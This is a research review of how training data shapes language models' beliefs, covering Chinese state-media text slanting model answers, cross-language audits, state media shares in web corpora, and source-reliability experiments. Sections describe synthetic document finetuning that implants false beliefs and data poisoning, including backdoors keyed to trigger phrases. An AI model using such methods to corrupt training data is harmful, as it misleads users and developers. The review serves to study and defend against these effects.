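For a direct test, the researchers trained a model on state text themselves. They used Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies of it went through continued pretraining on three Chinese corpora:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
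- CulturaX pages without state-coordinated text, matched by length

The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then finetuned every version, and the original model, on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions so that they could answer questions. They asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the new version's answer or the original's was more favourable to China. If the training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the new version about half the time.

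After training on 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. All three corpora made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on CulturaX both said it is. The model trained on scripted news said China is a democracy, and the one trained on other state-controlled news described a hybrid system.

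The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also changed, but less.

Of the six studies, only this one shows that training on state text causes a model's answers to change. The 80% somewhat overstates the effect of the scripts, because ordinary Chinese web pages also moved this model in the same direction. The difference between scripted and other state-controlled news is a fairer measure, but the researchers matched the two on topics as broad as "business and finance", so some of that difference may come from subject matter.

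The effect in a commercial model is probably smaller. State text made up all of the extra training text in the experiment, but makes up less than 2% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX. It also came last in training, and later text tends to influence a model more. Finetuning on Chinese instead of English instructions weakened the effect. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, and present it as a demonstration of a plausible mechanism. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

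### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from Chinese state text, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

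The researchers then tested more systems, using language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese question won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. They found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The language of the question clearly causes the difference, because the question is otherwise the same, but the reason for this effect is an inference. The models showed no clear preference for Chinese answers about Britain or the United States, so Chinese answers aren't simply warmer about everything. But even without government involvement, people may write more kindly about their own country in their own language. Companies may also have finetuned the models differently in each language.

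### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study helps test the first of these alternatives, that people everywhere write more kindly about home. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, once in English and once in that language. The local language produced more favourable answers mainly for countries with little press freedom. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the local-language answers were less favourable. If people everywhere wrote more kindly about home, the local language should have produced more favourable answers for all the countries.

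The researchers generally didn't find this pattern when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models aren't just more positive in the languages of countries with little press freedom. The pattern was also much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

This is still a correlation. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more democratic, and to have more varied text online. A sample of 37 countries is too small to separate these influences well.

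The mechanism may not be limited to propaganda. In a smaller test, the researchers asked three models, in the languages of 59 countries, when children should receive particular vaccines. The most common answer in every language was the American schedule. For countries with a different schedule, GPT-4o gave the country's own timing about 17% of the time where nearly all speakers of the language live there, and 8% where only 60% do. A health ministry can apparently influence answers too, if it publishes much of the text on its subject in its country's language.

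### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, repeated them on newer models and published the results on a website. He reports that every newer model still gives more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, including China this time, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89.

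According to *Model Audit*, one of the site's pages, the Chinese–English comparison covered nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used a panel of six models as judges. Unlike the original study, it left out questions that a model refused to answer. Gemini refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%, so their results cover fewer questions.

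DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a weakness in the method. Its answers in Chinese won only 59% of comparisons, because its answers in English were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language and ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages. A small gap between languages can therefore mean either that state media had little influence or that a model is equally favourable in every language. A company could also close the gap by translating every question into English before it reaches the model, without changing what the model had learned.

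Newer models also completed more of the official phrases, but changes to the test may explain part of the increase. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the new version of the test looks for the phrase's ending anywhere in the model's output, instead of only at the start. This rule applies to all the models, but the newer ones could write up to four times as much, which gave them more chances to match. Only the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment.

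### Adding text and removing it

Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. That seems reasonable. Finetuning choices could explain the results for one company or one language, but they less naturally explain a pattern that appears in models from several companies and varies with press freedom across dozens of countries.

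It is less clear how the control works, because a government can influence a corpus both by publishing its own text and by censoring other people's, and the audits measure the two effects together. Removing state articles should help if they cause most of the slant, but it would help much less if the main cause is that censors have kept criticism off the Chinese web. In that case, developers would have to find other text to add.

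As with the Pravda network, the direct test would be to train models with and without the text, but the researchers considered this too expensive. The size of the effect in commercial models is therefore unknown, though its direction is fairly well supported.

### State media from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts pages from state media outlets around the world, whereas Waight's group traced one government's wording across the web. Li and colleagues took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies them by funding, ownership and editorial control. They then extracted every page from those outlets' websites in FineWeb and its multilingual version, FineWeb-2, which produced 118 million articles in 114 languages.

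State media here includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets that the database classes as controlled, such as Russia's RT and Qatar's Al Jazeera. Counting by outlet also misses official wording on other websites, where Waight's group found most of its matches. State media outlets make up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, whereas 1.64% of CulturaX matched official text.

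The dataset also contains many repeated articles, although nobody chose to give them extra weight. FineWeb's developers removed copies within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus many times. Counting each web address once reduces the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, so the average English article appears almost four times.

Li and colleagues compared coverage of Crimea. State-controlled Russian outlets had 215,984 unique English articles in the data, and state-controlled Ukrainian outlets had 4,066. A Russian article states that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian one states that Russia "annexed" it. The Russian version would be far more common in a corpus of only these articles, but a real corpus also contains private newspapers, encyclopedias and other sources.

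The researchers gave four models state media articles to consult while answering questions about 251 disputed territories, so the results measure the effect of lookup rather than training. Each country's articles moved the answers towards that country's claims, and English-language articles had the strongest effect. Consulting state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2. Consulting Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 tests, which is unsurprising because the researchers scored the answers against Wikipedia.

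### Publishers who block crawlers

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while other state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

| Crawl | State media, share of all pages | Controlled share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages | Independent outlets, share of all pages |
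|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets had a smaller share of the corpus in 2025 than in early 2017. But their share of state media rose to 93% because independent outlets had fallen to about a twentieth of their 2013 share.

Li and colleagues identify two turning points. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. In 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while controlled pages changed much less. The researchers infer from the page counts that the 2024 shift happened because publishers opted out of web crawling.

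The American think tank FDD notes in a 2026 memo that most major established news sites block AI companies' crawlers because the leading companies don't pay for access. State media usually have no paywall, and a government that wants to spread its views has little reason to block a crawler. When a publisher opts out, even for good reasons, the outlets that stay open make up a larger share of the news that crawlers can collect. A quality classifier can't correct this, since it can only choose among the pages collected.

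The figures describe the public crawl, so a company that licenses newspaper archives could train on a very different mix. They also leave out private newspapers, so they don't show what share of all news in the corpus comes from controlled outlets.

Part of the rise occurs because the researchers applied the database's 2025 labels to every year. In 2025, the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe from independent to controlled, so about 9 million American pages count as controlled, including articles from years when the database would have listed the same outlets as independent. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%, but the final figure is 11 points lower.

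### Languages with little text

State media pages make up a tiny part of the huge English corpus but a substantial part of the text available in some smaller languages.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled share of state media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
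| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |

In Norwegian Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic, all of the state media text comes from independent public broadcasters, which may supply some of the best text in those languages, so a high share of state media isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda. The shares of state-controlled media for Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian may be underestimates, because the database has no label for some of the outlets.

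Waight and colleagues expect a government's influence to be strongest when it publishes a lot of text that repeats the same phrases, in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. Turkmen seems to fit this description much better than Russian. But neither group trained models with and without the state media pages in a small language. Such an experiment should cost far less than one in Chinese. Even Uyghur has about 30,000 state media pages, several times the 6,400 examples that were enough to change Llama 2's answers.

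## What makes a model believe a claim it was trained on

Training on 6,400 scripted news articles was enough to change Llama 2's answers about China, but it isn't clear why. The model may have responded to the number of articles, their agreement with one another or their official tone. Other experiments that varied such features separately show that a model can learn which of two sources is more reliable and then learn more from that source. But when every document about a false claim agrees, credible names make little difference, and a model may believe the claim even if each document warns that it is false.

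Researchers usually measure belief by asking indirect questions as well as direct ones, because a model may repeat a sentence from its training without using the information anywhere else.

### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can pick up a source's record from the training text alone:

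1. They took 4,000 famous people, wrote six questions about each one's life, and replaced most of the names with random aliases.
2. They wrote definitions that link an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag, a random string that plays the part of a source. Definitions with one tag always matched the questions, so the answers about "xyz" really were about Cleopatra. Definitions with another tag never matched.
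3. They finetuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the definitions and questions as separate documents.
4. They trained it further on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was right.
5. They asked the model about the people behind the new aliases.

The model answered more accurately when the definition had the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically clear across 20 runs with different tags, aliases and groups of people. Because both tags were random strings, the model can only have learned the difference in the first round of training. Favouring the reliable tag didn't help it in the second round, which had no questions to answer. The model learned how much to learn from a source without anyone setting out to train it to do so, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

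The researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen, and asked directly for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger on this test, but the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two rounds of training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model favors a source with a good record over one with a bad record, but weaker evidence that it favors a source with a good record over one with no record.

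A model can favor a source whose record is imperfect. When each tag was right half the time, the tags didn't affect what the model learned. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of aliases and the unreliable one for 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's right ones, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong ones. If pretraining works the same way, a model could learn a wrong year from a mostly accurate encyclopedia instead of the retired painter's correct one, even when other pages support him.

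It is uncertain whether pretraining works this way. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, so it may be stronger in today's much larger models. But it also depended on small details. It disappeared when the alias came after the name in the definition, and it weakened when the model was trained in larger batches, though the model then learned everything less well. The researchers note that they used only toy datasets.

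The researchers have a partial explanation. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would move a model's parameters. The researchers measured the angle between the gradient for a definition and the gradients for questions about the same alias. These gradients were closer in direction when the definition had the reliable tag, so training on that definition also improved the answers more. This describes how the extra learning happens but doesn't explain why the first round of training brings the gradients closer.

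Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, got a similar result with named sources. They finetuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

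| How often TechNews agreed with the unattributed descriptions | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model followed a source 92% of the time when that source had been right three times out of four, so it mostly picked the better source instead of following each in proportion to its record. The test measured only recall. When the researchers combined it with a task in which the model had to act like the chatbot described, the early results were inconclusive.

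In both experiments, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training data, which is all a model can check it against. An encyclopedia would count as reliable by this standard, partly because so many websites copy or paraphrase it. State media could too, in a language where official wording is common. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model because they appear to have consistent support.

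### Implanting a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested apparent credibility more directly, using synthetic document finetuning. This technique trains a model on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Safety researchers use it to create models with particular false beliefs for experiments. Slocum and colleagues used it on Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters:

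1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as papers, news articles and textbooks. It then came up with ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them. They averaged about 500 tokens.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text.

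They repeated this for 24 false claims, usually with a separate model for each. The models used most of the claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also tended to keep asserting the claims when a prompt warned that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against the claims over four turns. Training was less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

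To test whether credibility matters, the researchers made several versions of their documents. One cited well-known people and institutions, another cited invented ones, and a third cited nobody. Belief was about the same with all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that presents the model with highly technical text, so unfamiliar wording may have caused it rather than a loss of authority. The rewritten documents were also more generic, which is another possible cause.

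Other features had much larger effects. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world in places, were vague about the claim and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly raised the model's belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using a wider range of instructions for writing them made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but made it much better at applying the claim elsewhere.

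The researchers also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as using a larger set for the same amount of training. For one implausible claim, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

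Claims took hold more easily when the original model already gave the false answer a higher probability. On most measures, that probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims. A wrong year for a town's lead paint ban should therefore be easy to implant, because one year is about as plausible as the next and few other documents mention the ban.

### Why source reliability mattered in only some of the experiments

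These results seem to conflict, but the training data differed. In the experiments with random tags and invented news sources, the model had evidence that one source was usually wrong. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, all the new documents agreed on the claim, so the model could predict them better by learning it, whether they quoted a famous professor, an invented one or no one.

The model could in principle have used the famous institutions' record from pretraining, but if it did, the effect was too small to show up. This is less surprising given that the random tags had only a small effect, even though their record was perfect and the experiment was built around it. The researchers also compared credibility using their final set of documents, which already produced strong belief in most claims, so a trusted name could add little. The same comparison with 2,000 documents, where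 belief is only starting to form, would be a more sensitive test.

The study provides good evidence that a model can come to believe a false claim even when no prestigious source states it. It provides much less evidence about what happens when a respected source and an obscure one disagree. To test that, researchers would have to train one model on encyclopedia articles that give one year for the paint ban and an equal number of forum posts that give another, then train a second model with the years swapped.

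### Documents labelled as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that labelling unreliable text can be a very poor way to make it harmless. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that present each one as true. Before and after each document, they added several sentences warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. They then finetuned a large model, Qwen3.5, on the documents and asked it 50 questions about each claim.

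| Training documents | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents presenting the claim as true | 92.4% |
| The same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents that deny the claim directly | 0% and 7% (two claims tested) |

The warnings had almost no effect, even when they came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. When the model read the same documents in its prompt, it interpreted the warnings correctly, and belief was only 15.3%. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim did work, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold".

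Weaker labels also failed to prevent belief. The researchers tried several qualifiers, including calling a claim fictional and giving it a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller version of Qwen3.5, belief rose from 12% to above 97% with every qualifier. An Ars Technica article from May 2026, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, reports that attributing the documents to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website, didn't prevent belief either.

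So even if nobody rewrites the painter's thread, a model trained on it might still learn the year as fact if he expresses his doubt in a separate sentence. Fact-checking articles could have a similar problem if they repeat a rumour at length and add the verdict at the end.

To find out why this happens, Mayne and colleagues trained a model on the labelled documents along with 150 questions whose answers denied the claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as before while continuing to deny the claim, so learning the documents doesn't require believing them. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training, the model quickly went back to believing the claim. They conclude that training has a bias towards representing claims as true, though they don't know where the bias comes from.

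Pretraining corpora are full of fiction and debunked rumours, yet models still know that Harry Potter isn't real. One likely reason is that many other documents discuss him as a character in a book, whereas the experiment supplied thousands of documents about an invented event and none that treated it normally. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported a claim and half directly denied it. Belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. Labelled documents may therefore do less damage in pretraining, at least for well-known subjects. An obscure subject may have no other documents to correct the impression.

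The researchers also looked informally at retracted scientific papers, which often stay online with a notice at the top. In some cases, a model gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because the training data may also have contained copies from before the retraction.

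Mayne and colleagues also conclude that if models learn in pretraining to discount text that looks like misinformation, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested they might, that ability either doesn't extend to these documents or is weaker than people might expect. This seems fair, but fluent news articles rarely come with warnings attached, so a model may have had little opportunity to learn what such warnings mean for the text around them.

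### When training documents disagree

Real corpora often contain both a claim and its contradiction. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied the simplest case, in which the claims have no sources attached. He trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

Measuring which solution a model prefers is harder than it looks. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers and the model considers right and wrong equally likely overall. The correct answer then gets a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 5%, so the correct one easily beats any single wrong one. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up all the wrong answers:

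share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong answers)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth, and smaller models showed none. When all the errors in a type of problem followed the same false rule, the score was 48.8%. It fell slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were shorter. For one other false rule, which affected only the first step of a calculation, the score was 55.6%, so making errors consistent doesn't always remove the preference for the truth.

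Independent writers making random mistakes would probably give many different wrong years for the paint ban. A mistake in an encyclopedia that was copied from site to site, or a mistake in a government script, would give the same wrong year every time. Krestnikov's results suggest that training does little to filter out consistent errors like these. But the models were tiny, and their task was solving equations, which is different from remembering dates.

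In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining a model on text that included plausible misinformation about facts it already knew, and varied how much of the text was false. When at least half of the items were false, more than 55% of the model's answers switched from right to wrong. The model's general performance didn't suffer, so a developer who monitored only benchmark scores would probably miss the change.

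These experiments show that agreement and repetition matter, but they don't test either against credibility. If a few reliable documents contradict many unreliable ones, the evidence above supports two different predictions. A model might adopt the reliable documents' claim if it has learned how accurate each source has been, but it would adopt the more common claim if it follows frequency. The outcome probably depends on how clearly the training text identifies its sources, and ordinary pretraining text often doesn't identify them at all.

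### How few planted documents are enough

Research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training text, suggests that a small number of documents can affect a model. Krestnikov cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack large language models is nearly constant, so an attacker may not need many more for a larger model with a larger corpus. If that holds, judging a planted text by its source's share of the corpus can greatly understate the danger.

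But much of this research concerns backdoors, which are different from beliefs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, such as producing nonsense, that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The trigger can be a string that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a known subject has to compete with every page that gives the true version, and it has to affect answers to questions however people word them. We therefore can't infer how many documents it takes to change a belief from the number needed to create a backdoor.

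The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents in *Believe It or Not* is a better guide to belief, but it doesn't transfer directly to pretraining either. Those documents came at the end of the model's training, in a mixture that was only half ordinary web pages. The same documents could have less effect if they were spread through trillions of tokens. But far fewer might be enough for a rumour that no other page mentions.

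### Sources named in the prompt

A model can see the source of a claim in its prompt, as it can with lookup, but it often can't see the source of a claim it learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, showed the difference by giving a small Qwen model false facts in a marked part of its prompt. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

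They then finetuned the model on documents about 10,000 other false facts, placing each fact in the prompt before its document. After this, the model treated new facts in the prompt much more like its own knowledge. On simple questions, it did so 86% of the time, up from 9%. It invented supporting evidence and dismissed the true version as outdated. Models trained on documents about the particular fact still believed it more deeply, and were more likely to keep believing it when a user objected.

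Most tests of whether models trust authoritative sources put the sources in the prompt, because changing a prompt takes much less compute than training a model. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents with web addresses attached and instructed them to ignore untrustworthy ones. In one task, the only document that answered the question was a piece of fan fiction, so the correct response was "I don't know". In another, the fan fiction contradicted an article in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the fan fiction.

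| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give Britannica's answer | Used fan fiction in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The models clearly favoured the encyclopedia when the two sources disagreed, especially the models that reason before answering. Without a better source, they usually repeated the worse one. They could identify which sources were trustworthy, but didn't always act on it. In one case, Gemini identified fan fiction as a non-factual source in its reasoning, then included an invented grant programme from the story in its summary. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but whether models ignore the sources they recognise as bad is worth testing separately.

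Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested how models respond to claims of authority without a supporting document. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with an added sentence saying that somebody had chosen a particular wrong answer. On questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to the wrong answer 41.1% of the time when the sentence attributed it to a subject expert, and 12.5% of the time when the sentence attributed the same answer to most people.

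Following an expert can be reasonable. Accuracy was 84.9% when the sentence credited the expert with the right answer, compared with 49.2% for the plain question. A better test is whether a model takes the source's stated reliability into account, so the researchers described the source of the wrong answer as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Switched with a 20% reliable source | 50% | 90% |
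|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the stated reliability, while Qwen followed sources about equally often whether they were usually right or usually wrong. GPT-5.4 rarely followed any source. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, and reasoning models did better in *The SMeL Test*.

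In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did let their models reason, but used much smaller ones, with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was correct. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about equal influence. They measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. In two of the models, the dog's hint produced an average shift of at least 2, which is enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 71%.

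They then compared the models with an ideal reasoner. Suppose a source picks the right answer out of four with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the wrong answers at random. Its hint should shift the log-odds by

log(3r ÷ (1 − r))

The shift should be zero when r is 25%, because the source is then only guessing, and negative when the source does worse than that. Raising r from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.89, but it increased by 1.46 in the Qwen model and 0.40 in the Gemma model. Both models still moved towards the hint when the prompt described the source as never right, and slightly towards it when the prompt attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". They moved away from an answer only when the hint itself said that the answer was wrong. *Negation Neglect* found a similar pattern, in which direct denials worked and warnings about the text did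 not, although that effect occurs in training and this one occurs when the model reads a prompt.

Repetition can also outweigh authority within a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when documents conflict, models generally prefer the more credible source, but repeating the less credible source's information can reverse that preference. Instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent the reversal, and finetuning models to prevent it worked better.

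These prompt experiments don't show what a model would have learned by training on the same documents. Qwen3.5 mostly rejected the story about Ed Sheeran when the labelled documents were in its prompt, but accepted it after training on them. A model that gives Britannica more weight than fan fiction in its prompt could therefore still learn claims from both in pretraining. Ahdritz and Kleiman think the models' poor handling of sources may come from pretraining on documents that don't state their origin, so a model can only infer the source from style. They suggest labelling training documents with their web domains.

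## Keeping a record of where text came from

Labelling training documents with their web domains, as Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest, should be fairly easy, because web corpora usually store the address of each page. Most developers leave the address out of the training text. Stored addresses also let developers exclude a source, researchers trace an answer back to training documents, and governments require companies to disclose what they collected. But a page's address is often a poor guide to where its words came from, which limits all of these uses.

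### What a corpus stores about a page

Each document in FineWeb-Edu comes with its web address, quality score and length in tokens, according to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025). The developers of FineWeb, its parent corpus, sorted the English pages by crawl, so a researcher can tell roughly when the crawler fetched each one. For the retired painter's thread on lead paint, this record would hold the forum's address, a crawl date and a score. It wouldn't show when he wrote the post, that he had spent his working life painting houses, or whether anybody had checked the year he gave.

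A web address shows where the crawler found a text, which may have originated elsewhere. Of the pages that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state text, only 12% came from a known government or news site, so searching for those sites' addresses would have missed most of them.

Deduplication can make the record worse. When forty sites carry the same encyclopedia article, the pipeline keeps one copy, which might be the one on a paint shop's website. The record then gives the paint shop as the source. It also won't show that forty sites had the article, unless the developers save the count.

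Rephrasing causes a different problem, because the rewritten page never existed on the web. If the developers keep the original address with it, a confident sentence that the painter never wrote could carry the address of his forum. Without the address, nobody can check the rewrite against the original.

Developers could prevent much of this loss by saving a little more information as the pipeline runs, such as the addresses of deleted copies and, for rewritten text, the original document and the prompt. The programs already have this information when they delete or rewrite a page. These records still wouldn't show which of the forty copies came first, because a crawl date only records when the crawler visited a page.

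### Labels that the model can see

A source label is a marker of origin, such as a web domain, that developers put before a document during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random tags as labels and found that a model could learn which tag marked reliable text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested whether a label helps a model learn facts from a corpus that is mostly junk.

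The researchers trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from biographies the models were supposed to learn, with each person's details appearing 100 times. The other seven eighths came from biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, so large that most of them never appeared. They then measured how much information about the first group the models stored per parameter.

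| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Information stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| With junk | 100 | up to 20 times less |
| With junk | 300 | 3 times less |
| With junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 2 times less |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 300 | about the same |

The label was a single special token before each useful document. Nothing in the training marked the token as a sign of quality, but the models still learned to prioritize text that carried it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and expect that adding domain names to a whole corpus would help a model identify the domains rich in knowledge.

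The comparison with Wikipedia is only partly right. The junk biographies counted as junk because each person appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them, not because the text was false or badly written. When the researchers replaced them with biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, the repeated biographies did not interfere with learning the useful facts, even without a label. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model concentrate on text whose claims recur. Such text includes both encyclopedias and networks of websites that publish the same false story every day.

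### Web addresses in realistic training

At Princeton, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method works as follows:

1. For the first 90% of training, put the page's domain before each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads the label but doesn't have to predict it.
2. For the last 10%, train on ordinary text without labels.

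The second stage matters because people rarely put a web domain before their questions. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without labels, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without them.

With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers also found gains with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three web corpora, including the loosely filtered C4.

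The gain was uneven. Scores rose 5.2 points on one test of elementary science, which accounts for just over half of the improvement in the average, and fell on three of the ten tests. The labels added only 0.2 points on MMLU, the academic exam. The score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but the ordinary model with more data reached 37.8. The researchers had the budget for only one run of each experiment, though they argue that chance variation should be low.

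To find out what the model was using, the researchers changed the labels. Replacing each domain with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" for Wikipedia, gave the same average of 56.7. Using only the domain's ending, such as "org", gave 56.2. Short topic descriptions written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6, but producing them took about as much computing time as training the model.

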